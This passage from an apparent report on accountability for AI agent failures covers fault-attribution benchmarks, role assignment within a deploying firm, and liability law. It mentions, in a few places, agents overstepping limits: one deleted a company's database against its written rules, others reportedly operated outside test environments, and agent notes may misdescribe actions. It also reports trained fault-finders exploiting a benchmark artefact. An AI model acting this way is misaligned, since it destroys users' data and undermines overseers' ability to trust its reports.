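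Some recent scores look far higher, partly because of how researchers build their tests. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. They therefore know exactly where each error is, which experts can't know when they read a natural failure, but inserting an error can leave traces.

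Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such a trace in 311 runs of one agent that plays text games. The agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time without using the reasoning's content. Models trained on these runs scored 99.7% to 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error itself, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of models without that training fell by at most 9.

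| Test | Fault-finder | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: 184 natural failures | Best result for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| The same 184 failures | GPT-5, prompted directly | 44.6% | 16.3% |
| Xu and Gao: 311 inserted errors | Three models without special training | – | 56–59% |
| Xu and Gao: the same errors | Models trained on this test | – | 99.7–100% |
| Xu and Gao: 55 natural failures from another test | GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 54.5% each |

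These results also make it harder to interpret the claim in *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) that fault-finding in the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro is "nearly saturated". A near-perfect score there may mean that a model has learned where the reasoning stops. As a precaution, *BLADE* (2026) removes the data that reveals the errors' locations before testing any method.

The 55 natural failures are the closest match to what a company would face, because errors in its payment system wouldn't be planted either. A tool that finds the right step in 54.5% of cases gives an investigator somewhere to start reading. If the manufacturer disciplined staff based only on the tool's output, it would act on the wrong step nearly half the time. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, since most of the models in these tests are older.

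The models without special training relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it, the models' accuracy fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. An automated investigator may therefore have the same weakness as the agent's self-report, because an agent whose notes misdescribe its actions could mislead it.

Xu and Gao found another problem in Aegis, a test unrelated to the governance layer of the same name. The task is to identify every agent at fault in a conversation. On a common measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only a completely correct list counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. A firm buying a fault-finding tool should ask whether its advertised score gives credit for answers that also blame agents not at fault.

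### When the log is missing

Sometimes an investigator has only the text the agents produced, for instance because somebody pasted it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to work out which agent wrote each part.

Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely it is to choose particular words. A reader doesn't notice, but an auditor with all the keys can move along the text a short stretch at a time and calculate which agent's pattern fits best. Where the best fit changes, one agent probably stopped and another began. In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens (words and word fragments) to the right agent. Two ordinary language models given only the text assigned less than 33% correctly.

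Knowing who wrote a passage is easier than knowing who made the mistake. In a separate experiment on Zhang's failures, the researchers removed the agents' names from the logs and asked a language model which agent was at fault. With the hidden patterns, the model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on how it read the log. Without them, it was right in at most 4.2%. With names and logs intact, the range was about 33% to 54%. The method recovers roughly half of the accuracy lost by removing the names, but even with full logs, the model was right only about half the time at best.

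The method also works only if every agent had a key from the start. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and the experiments didn't test attempts to forge or erase it. The method would probably be useless in case A, because a payment order contains only a name, an account number and an amount, which is too little text to hold a pattern. It might help if the payment agent had acted on a long report that several other agents wrote. Even then, as *Auditable Agents* acknowledges, this kind of recovery can't repair an altered record or show whether an action complied with policy.

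It is hard to say how often investigators will face missing or unreliable logs. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. Most involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. They infer that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This evidence is indirect, since a security flaw doesn't show that a log is missing, and it comes from their own scanner. They also propose six questions to ask about any agent product, including what happens when logs are missing. For the Aegis governance layer, they answer that it has no built-in recovery and depends on evidence from elsewhere. A buyer can ask its vendor the same question before signing.

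### From a faulty component to an accountable person

Suppose a tool correctly reports that the name check failed at 10:14. The report identifies a piece of software, which can't explain itself to the finance director or bear any consequences. Zhang and colleagues use "failure-responsible agent" to mean the agent whose mistake caused the failure. A manufacturer that told its supplier "the payment agent was responsible" would not have named anyone who could answer for the failure.

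According to Neely, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended on 24 November 2026 that the law be able to hold people or companies accountable when agents carry out tasks that would otherwise fall to them. Neely concludes that a firm bears the consequences of poor records, because the agent will never be the defendant.

To trace the name check to a person, the investigator starts with the log, which lists the finance software team as the source of the check. The team's documents show who specified it, who wrote it and who accepted it. The investigator then asks what each person knew at the time and what they had the power to change. The investigator may find that several people share responsibility to different degrees, or may find a task that the firm never gave to anyone.

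Even a complete reconstruction may change nothing. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made this objection to transparency in general. They argued that people can see inside a system without understanding it, that an organisation can hide important information among everything else it discloses, and that disclosure achieves little when its recipients have no power to act.

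The objection is right about logs that nobody has the authority to act on, as Bovens's definition of accountability already implies. It is weaker as an argument for keeping fewer records. In case A, the finance director has power over the staff involved and would probably have used it against the clerk if the log had not included the account numbers. Ananny and Crawford also recommend examining the whole system, including the people and institutions around the software, instead of only the software. In case A that means looking beyond the run of 3 November.

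## Assigning responsibility inside the deploying firm

In case A, an investigator can trace the forged payment to a faulty name check, a missing test and a bank login that could pay any account. Whether anybody answers for those faults depends on what the manufacturer decided before 3 November. If it never gave anyone the job of testing the check, it can only choose somebody to hold responsible afterwards. The easiest choice is the clerk, the only person whose actions that morning appear in the log.

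### What each role can answer for

The table shows what the holders of seven roles at the manufacturer can fairly answer for, given what each could have known and changed.

| Role | Holder | Can answer for | Can't fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent owner | Head of accounts payable | The agent's purpose, its permissions and whether it keeps running | A hidden fault in a check that another team described as working |
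| Policy author | Financial controller | The rules, the thresholds and their fit with the written policy | Code that gives a sound rule false facts |
| Platform or security team | Head of the platform team | Getting every call to the layer, testing changes, keeping the log | How much fraud risk the business should accept |
| Approver | Finance manager | A decision made with enough information, time and authority | Anything the screen didn't show |
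| Holder of the override | Treasurer | Releasing a blocked payment, and the reason given | The rule that blocked it |
| Internal audit | Head of internal audit | Testing the right things and reporting what it finds | Individual payments |
| Senior executive | Finance director | Giving each of these jobs to someone with the time and power to do it | Details that a competent subordinate had in hand |

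The agent owner, in this case the head of accounts payable, is in the most awkward position because she can't read the code of the name check. But she can refuse to let the agent start until somebody shows her what happens to an invoice with the wrong account number. She is responsible for requesting that demonstration, and the people who run it are responsible for its accuracy.

Some of these jobs need to go to different people. Internal auditors who write rules end up auditing their own work, and a person who asks for a payment shouldn't also approve it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) illustrates its proposal with an email agent whose settings send each draft for approval to the "initiator", the person who started the task. That works for checking that an email matches what its sender meant, but with payments the same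 setting would let a clerk approve their own instruction.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework divides the work more simply, among four groups. Key decision makers, such as board members and department heads, set the permitted uses and the escalation process. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the usage policy and report problems.

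IMDA presents this as an illustration, and it does not make clear who would be responsible for the €50,000 limit. It could be the decision makers, who define what agents may do, or the product team, who define the requirements. The illustration also has no separate role for internal audit.

In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore built a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for the application's responsible use, including human oversight, and confirms that it suits its purpose. A technology risk team advises on controls, the development team builds and maintains the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. Because the risk team only advises, the owner can't pass the decision to it. The arrangement would need strengthening for agents that make payments, because the firm may not be able to recover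 money sent to a thief as easily as a specialist can correct a draft.

### Changing a rule

One person should write each rule and another should approve it. At the manufacturer, the financial controller both wrote and approved policy version 14, so nobody else had to read it. A second reader might still have missed the fault in case A, because it was in the name check, not the policy. The procedure for changing rules therefore also has to cover the code that supplies the facts those rules use.

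Suppose the manufacturer now wants to compare account numbers instead of names. The change could go through these steps:

| Step | Who does it | What the record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Head of accounts payable | The loss in case A, and the sentence of written policy that the old check failed to apply |
| Write | Finance software team | The new code, its version number and its author |
| Test | Platform team | The test cases, the expected results and the actual ones |
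| Approve | Finance director | Name, time, and the test results she saw |
| Release | Platform team | Policy version 15, in force from 30 November 2026 at 09:00 |
| Review | Financial controller | After a month, how many payments the check held and how many of those were genuine |

Testing the new check requires both old payments and made-up invoices. At 100 invoices a week, the manufacturer has about 1,300 payments from the last three months to run through it. Suppose the check would have held 26 of them. In 20 cases the supplier had changed banks, so the policy requires a hold. In the other six, somebody had typed the account number with spaces, which the team can fix before release. The old payments show wrong blocks but contain too few forgeries to show wrong permits, so the platform team also has to make up invoices with wrong account numbers and confirm that the layer holds every one.

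The record should also include a plan in case the new version fails. Software teams usually restore the previous version, but here that would bring back the fault. A person would have to check bank details by hand until the team repaired version 15.

Releasing a change to a few users first limits the damage if the tests missed something. In 2024, CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and millions of Windows computers crashed. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, blame "a single ungoverned automated agent" for losses of $5.4 billion to $10 billion in the outage, but it is better evidence for releasing changes in stages than for the dangers of AI agents. IMDA's revised framework also added advice on managing changes, because a small change can have large effects in a complex system.

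If the security team learns of a new fraud on a Friday afternoon, it should be able to tighten a rule at once, without waiting for approval. Loosening a rule can nearly always wait. Case B shows that tightening has drawbacks too, so the emergency change should expire after a day unless the usual approver confirms it.

Vendors also change a firm's policy without asking anyone there, as Cursor did when it altered its default settings, so somebody has to watch for such changes. At PwC Singapore, the development team monitors model changes and puts updates through its standard procedure instead of leaving them to users.

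An AI agent can even propose the rules. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, described one such agent at a large bank in a June 2026 consultation report. The agent looks for new kinds of fraud and drafts rules to stop them, and the bank's fraud analytics team approves every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped create or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period of 2025.

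The FSB doesn't report how many drafts the team rejected or how many genuine card payments the new rules stopped, so the case shows little about the quality of the review. It also leaves unclear who counts as the author of each rule. The agent can't explain a rule to a customer whose card stopped working, and naming the whole team as author doesn't make any one person responsible for explaining it. The bank could solve this by having one analyst adopt each draft as its author and another approve it.

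### One named owner for each agent

The simplest way to assign responsibility is to name one person for each agent. Everybody then knows whom to call when something goes wrong, and the named person has a reason to switch off the agent when it no longer has a purpose.

IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and tracking all agents in a central system. Of these three, only the human user is certain to be able to explain what happened and face consequences. If the manufacturer ties its payment agent to a supervising agent, it has to trace the chain up to a person. A department needs a named head for the same reason.

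IMDA also recommends, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the clerk may pay no more than €5,000 by hand, an agent acting for the clerk shouldn't pay €48,000. The manufacturer's agent could have a higher limit of its own, but then the log should record that it acted under that authority and not the clerk's. Otherwise the clerk seems to have authorised a payment above the clerk's limit.

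Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which IMDA cites as an example of an identity system extended to agents, requires whoever creates an agent identity to name a sponsor. The sponsor answers for the agent's business purpose and decides whether it should keep its access, while a separate owner manages the technical settings. The head of accounts payable could therefore be the sponsor without understanding the code. But the software can check only that the field contains a name, so a busy developer may enter whoever is convenient, even someone who barely knows the agent exists.

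Naming an owner for every machine identity is also difficult because there are so many. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities, which include service accounts and access tokens as well as agents, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1 in companies. At that ratio, a firm with 500 employees would have 40,000 machine identities, and if 50 managers shared them equally, each would own 800. Naming owners only for agents, which are just part of that total, would be far more manageable, but it would have missed the stray token in the PocketOS case.

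Ownership also becomes less clear when one agent hands work to another. Kurtz and Krawiecka call each handover a potential accountability gap. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent passes a forged invoice to the payment agent, the two owners may each assume the other's agent checked it. The firm can settle this in advance by making whoever owns the agent that issues the tool call responsible for checking the bank details, whatever the earlier agent did.

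### Business, risk function and audit

Many large companies, and most banks, divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement called the three lines model. Business units run the activity and manage its risks. A risk or compliance function sets standards and challenges the business units. Internal audit examines both and reports to the board.

The model addresses a problem that a single owner can't solve. The head of accounts payable wants invoices paid on time and may be too optimistic about the agent. A risk officer with no stake in payment speed would be more likely to ask for the missing test. An auditor could then pick 30 payments and check their account numbers against the suppliers' files, without relying on the department head or the risk officer.

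IMDA gives an example of regular review by somebody outside the transaction. At Dayos, an agent handles about 60% of support tickets without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits a sample of its work biweekly. Engineers approve the agent's actions on another 30%, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%. Dayos relies on later review for the 60% because it considers those actions fully reversible. But they include password resets, which aren't always fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back, but the impostor may already have read the user's files.

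The three lines model fails when each group treats another group's check as the real one. Suppose the financial controller, the head of security and the head of accounts payable approve the policy as a committee. After case A, the controller says that security had reviewed the check, security says that finance understood the suppliers, and accounts payable says that the committee had approved it. All three may be telling the truth, but the finance director still has nobody who answers for the decision. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. A committee can still advise, as long as one named member makes the decision and the minutes record any objections.

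The model also fails when the second group starts running the controls. If the security team writes the rules and operates the layer, it cannot judge them independently, so somebody else has to challenge them. A company with 40 employees may have no risk department or internal auditor, but it could ask its outside accountant to test the payment controls once a year.

### A senior manager by name

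British financial regulation puts responsibility on named senior managers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager personally, but it has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

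In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, used this power to fine TSB Bank's former chief information officer £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them then had trouble using their accounts. The regulator found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its outsourcing properly. The case didn't involve AI, but a senior manager whose bank buys an agent could likewise be asked what they did to check the vendor's assurances.

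The reasonable steps for overseeing an AI agent are less settled. *AI in financial services* (2026), which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority last updated on 1 December, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and testing programmes. These examples are not rules, but a senior manager who ignored them would probably find it harder to argue that they had taken reasonable steps.

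International guidance also emphasises the board and senior management. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes their role in the FSB's June draft as "pivotal". The draft warns that a firm without clear accountability may overlook critical problems, and that employees may adopt unauthorised AI tools. The FSB published the final version on 15 October. Its 12 practices include oversight by senior leaders, clear responsibilities for AI and its risks, and human supervision in proportion to an agent's autonomy, as listed in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The final version covers agents in more detail than the draft did. It asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human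 oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. A bank could therefore follow them without making clear which executive answers for a particular agent. The British regime is stricter on that point because it assigns duties to individuals.

Personal accountability works best for decisions that only a senior person can make, such as paying for enough approvers or delaying a launch. It's a poor way to find a faulty line of code, and an executive may respond by collecting signed assurances from subordinates without testing any of them. It may also encourage wrongly blocking actions, since a late payment to a supplier is much less likely than a fraud to break a regulator's rule. It also doesn't apply to the manufacturer, which isn't a financial firm. The manufacturer can copy the useful part by writing down what its finance director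 answers for, but its board will have to check whether she did it, because no regulator will.

### Whether named owners prevent incidents

The case for naming owners rests mainly on reasoning. The FSB's warning about overlooked problems is plausible, but its discussion of the risk does not compare firms with and without clear accountability. PwC Singapore's case study describes who does what but does not report whether errors changed. Cheng and colleagues say their email agent is an illustration, not an empirical evaluation.

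The effect of naming an owner for every agent would be difficult to measure. Firms that do so probably also test more and grant narrower permissions, so a lower incident rate wouldn't show that naming owners had helped. A firm could instead assign owners to half of its agents at random and compare incident rates after a year. But if 2% of agents without an owner caused a serious incident each year and ownership halved that, the firm would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few firms could run a trial that large alone.

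The time a firm takes to switch off a misbehaving agent would be easier to measure. A firm could run drills, raising a false alarm about a few agents and timing how long it takes to reach somebody with the power to stop them. This would show whether the listed owners can act, though it wouldn't prove that owners prevent incidents.

Naming owners is worth doing even without that evidence, because it takes little effort and the finance director needs someone to question after a loss. But it is not a substitute for narrow permissions or a tested check, which can stop a bad payment no matter who owns the agent.

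### One accountable person per decision

Combining the three models, the manufacturer could assign the decisions behind cases A and B as follows:

| Decision | Case | Accountable person | What that person has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a login that can pay any account | A | Head of accounts payable | Whether anyone asked the bank for a narrower one |
| Set the limit at €50,000 | A | Financial controller | Why that figure, for which there is a good answer |
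| Compare only suppliers' names | A and B | Head of the finance software team | What the specification required and who reviewed the code |
| Start using the check without trying a wrong account number | A and B | Head of the platform team | Why nobody ran the test |
| Set no review deadline for held payments | B | Financial controller | Whether anyone asked production which suppliers could stop the factory |
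| Leave nobody on duty to release payments at the weekend | B | Finance director | Why the firm ran the agent at times when nobody could decide |
| Release the held payment on Monday at 08:40 | B | Finance manager | Very little, since the decision was right |

The clerk isn't named among those responsible, because the instruction to pay the week's invoices was routine. The programmer who wrote the name check isn't named either. He answers to the head of his team, who decides how much review the team's code gets and answers to the finance director for the result.

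The assignments are fair only if the manufacturer made them before the loss. If nobody had told the head of the platform team that testing the check was part of the job, the finance director answers for the missing test, because it was her job to assign that work. She also can't judge her own entries in the table, so internal audit should take those to the board.

Some entries depend on what people told one another. The head of accounts payable owns the agent, so she answers for its permissions, including the bank login. But if the platform team knew that the bank offered a narrower login and didn't tell her, the head of that team has more to answer for than she does.

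### When finance asks for an exception to security's rule

In a variant of case A, the security team has written a sound rule that holds every payment to a new account number, with a check that works. The finance team complains about delays and asks for an exception for payments under €50,000 to suppliers that the firm has used for more than five years. The bearings maker qualifies, so when the thief's invoice for €48,000 arrives in its name, the payment goes through without being held.

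Security is the rule's named owner, but the rule would have stopped the payment without the exception. Finance only asked for the exception, and if the firm punished every request, employees would stop reporting wrong blocks. The person who approved the exception should answer for the risk it created. At the manufacturer, the approver should be the finance director, because she is responsible for both fraud losses and the cost of paying suppliers late.

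Before she decides, finance should supply the cost of the delays, and security should say which frauds the exception would let through. Suppose the exception would avoid 15 holds a quarter, each costing €100 in staff time. It would save €6,000 a year, so a single €48,000 fraud would cancel eight years of savings. If the exception would also prevent one loss like case B's €90,000 every ten years, it would save another €9,000 a year on average, and the firm would break even if it let through one €48,000 fraud about every three years.

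The answer changes if somebody failed in their own part:

| What happened | Who answers for the €48,000 |
|---|---|
| Security described the danger, and the finance director approved the exception | Finance director |
| Finance wrongly told her that the bank verifies new account numbers | Head of accounts payable, who made the request |
| Security told her that another check would catch forged invoices, and no such check existed | Head of security |
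| Security added the exception after a phone call, without anyone's approval | Head of security |

If the finance director refuses the exception and the layer then holds a genuine payment for so long that the factory stops, she answers for that loss as well. Otherwise she could protect herself by refusing every request.

The log has to keep the exception separate from the rule. In the format of Microsoft's toolkit, the security team could write the exception as a separate rule called `long-standing-supplier`, with a higher priority than `bank-details-changed` and its own author, approver and expiry date. The log entry for the forged invoice would then list the exception as the matching rule. If the team had edited the original rule instead, an investigator would find only security's rule and might never learn that finance had asked for the change.

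## How the law divides responsibility between vendor and deployer

The supplier still waiting for its €48,000 has a contract with the manufacturer. The manufacturer can't meet the claim by naming someone from its list of accountable people, such as the head of its platform team. Recovering any of that money from the firms that built the agent is usually harder than establishing what the manufacturer owes.

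### What the deployer owes outsiders

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said the opposite. Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

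Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the case doesn't establish that a company must pay for software errors it took reasonable care to prevent. Air Canada also relied on a contract term without supplying the contract, and disputed the value of the discounted fare without offering a figure, so the tribunal assumed that any evidence it had would not have helped it. A deployer that withholds its decision log risks the same inference. But a small-claims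 decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one didn't consider whether a vendor shared the blame.

California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* analysis notes that state law already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, adds that a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or argue that others were at fault, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

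AB 316 therefore doesn't divide responsibility between vendor and deployer. If an outsider sues both, they can blame each other but not the agent. The outsider still has to prove the rest of the case, including carelessness if the claim is for negligence.

The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. A classifier fits that definition, but a fixed €50,000 limit probably doesn't. This matters little in practice, because nobody could plausibly claim that a fixed limit acted on its own.

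### What the FTC chair said

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a tool does what somebody told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a further claim that where AI companies had said a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it following instructions. Ferguson wanted to rely on the FTC's existing powers, and thought the ones it uses against firms that don't report data breaches might also cover AI developers.

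Ferguson announced no federal logging standard in these remarks, and Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision backs them. Zweifel-Keegan goes further than Ferguson did, arguing in *A view from DC* that the emphasis on audit trails "creates a de facto federal standard", so that firms will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task, with what permissions and limits. Keeping such logs is good advice, since a firm under investigation would want them, but a firm without them has not broken a federal logging rule.

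Accounts also differ on whom the remarks concern. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) applies them to businesses that use agents. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, notes that Reuters took them to be about developers, but argues that the same reasoning applies to whoever gave the instruction, often someone who works for the deployer.

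Ferguson's claim about audit trails is too broad as a general account of what agents do. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules when it deleted the company's database, but Brinsa notes that it stayed within the access it had. In that case, the agent's access is therefore a better guide to responsibility than its written rules.

Ferguson's record suggests that vendors wouldn't answer for everything their customers do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the provider of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or ought to know, that a customer plans something illegal. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025. But according to reports that Zweifel-Keegan cites, the agency opened a formal investigation in September 2026 into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates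 AI models, partly over agents that operated outside their test environments.

The Australian parliamentary committee's proposal of November 2026, which Neely identifies as Recommendation 22, would more clearly make the deployer responsible, because the manufacturer would otherwise pay invoices itself. The proposal has no legal force unless parliament acts on it.

### When the vendor acts for the deployer

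An outsider sometimes has good reason to sue the vendor. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Mobley had received 80 to 100 rejections through Workday's software and believed it discriminated by race, age and disability. Suing each employer separately would have been slow, and no single employer could have shown how the software treated other employers' applicants.

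In July 2024, the court accepted that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that this applies where an employer has delegated functions that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates. Seyfarth, another law firm, notes that the court contrasted such vendors' tools with spreadsheets and email programs, which are not agents because nobody has delegated responsibility to them.

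The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 the court let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law doesn't cover disparate-impact claims by job applicants.

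The latest substantive ruling, on 22 June 2026, went further on the vendor's own liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday wanted its liability under California's employment discrimination law to depend on its customers' liability. Lin refused because an agent under that law is directly liable for the regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf, so an applicant doesn't first have to establish that the employer is liable. She also struck out a separate theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff.

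All of these rulings decide which claims can proceed. None finds that Workday's software discriminated, and the company says the claims are false.

For governance software, much would depend on who makes the decision. A vendor whose product merely applies the manufacturer's €50,000 limit resembles the maker of a spreadsheet, while one whose classifier decides which applicants an agent may reject looks more like Workday. The theory also applies only where a law regulates the delegated function and extends to agents, as employment discrimination laws do. The supplier in case B could not use it, because no comparable law governs how a company schedules its payments.

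### Defective software as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. As Hennis explains, the manufacturer is liable without proof of fault when a defective product injures a person, damages their property or destroys data they don't use for work. American courts have been less willing to apply product liability law to software. Haykel (2025) reports in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that they usually treat software sold on its own as a service.

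The directive also covers defective components. Suppose a landlord buys an AI system that controls a building's heating and includes governance software from another company. A defect in that software lets through a command that shuts off the heating during a frost, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins a tenant's furniture. The tenant can claim against both the maker of the whole system and the maker of the defective software. If both are liable, the tenant can recover the full amount from either and leave the two companies to divide the cost. Using the system doesn't in itself make the landlord a manufacturer, although national law may hold it liable for carelessness.

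An injured person rarely has the vendor's records. Under the directive, a claimant who offers enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

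That presumption concerns evidence the defendant has, so it may not help when nobody kept a log. A second rule may help in that case. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal role, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

Businesses gain little from these rules because only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes purely financial losses and property used only for work. It would not cover PocketOS's database or the customer records in Hennis's example of an agent that merges two entries by mistake. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves most losses between companies to national law and contract.

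### When a deployer becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act assigns duties and lets authorities fine firms that neglect them, but it doesn't set compensation. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, and it also sets duties on oversight and logs.

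Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's heavier duties if it does any of the following:

| What the deployer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system | The manufacturer rebrands a bought recruitment tool and offers it to its subsidiaries |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | It retrains the tool in a way the vendor's assessment never covered |
| Changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | It uses a general office agent to rank job applicants |

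The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. A manager who asks an office agent to sort CVs may turn the manufacturer into a provider, with duties to manage risks, document the system and have it assessed. The original vendor must then cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A vendor that includes this restriction in its terms can therefore leave the deployer to meet those duties without its help.

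Ordinary configuration shouldn't have this effect. If the vendor's instructions let a customer choose a threshold, choosing one is normal use. Removing an approval step that the vendor's safety assessment relied on is much closer to a substantial modification.

The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties along with the Act's rules on human oversight. They don't seem to have changed who counts as a provider. Hennis, writing after the postponement in September 2026, describes the same roles and the same three ways to move between them.

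The Product Liability Directive has a similar rule. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. If the landlord in the heating example rewrote the system's safety limits, the tenant might be able to claim against the landlord without proving fault.

### A rule that ties the loss to the quality of a control

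American payment law already makes the loss from an unauthorised payment depend on the quality of a security check. The rule is in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. It governs wire transfers and similar payments by businesses. When a bank pays out on a disputed order, a court works through these steps:

1. If the customer authorised the order, the customer bears the loss.
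2. If the customer didn't, the court asks whether the bank and the customer had agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders. Without one, the bank generally has to refund the money.
3. If they had, the bank has to refund the money unless the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, along with any written limits the customer had set.
4. If the bank did all that, the customer bears the loss unless it proves that the thief didn't get in through its staff, its systems or information it controlled.

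A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If a customer turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to rely on a weaker one, it bears the loss as if the weaker one had been reasonable.

Two appeals court cases show how this works. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves ordered about $589,000 in transfers from a building company's account. The bank's software gave the transfers high risk scores, but nobody at the bank reviewed them. The bank also set its security questions to appear for every payment over $1, which gave malicious software on the customer's computer many chances to record the answers. The court held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable.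 In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the customer had declined a control that required two people to approve each transfer. Thieves stole $440,000, and the court left the loss with the customer.

The same approach would suit some disputes about agents. Suppose a vendor offers a control that holds every payment to a new account, and the manufacturer refuses it in writing to save time. It would be fair for the manufacturer to bear a loss the control would have prevented. If the vendor's only control was a prompt so frequent that nobody read it, *Patco* suggests the vendor should bear more of the loss. This approach gives both sides a reason to improve the control before a loss occurs.

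But Article 4A fits agents poorly. A security procedure checks who sent an order, and an agent with valid credentials passes that check even when it is paying a forged invoice. The first step may then settle the dispute, because the customer gave its agent authority to send payments. Whether that authority covers a particular mistaken payment depends on the general law of agency, which developed for human agents. The test of reasonableness also relies on what similar firms do, and companies have not yet agreed on standard controls for agents.

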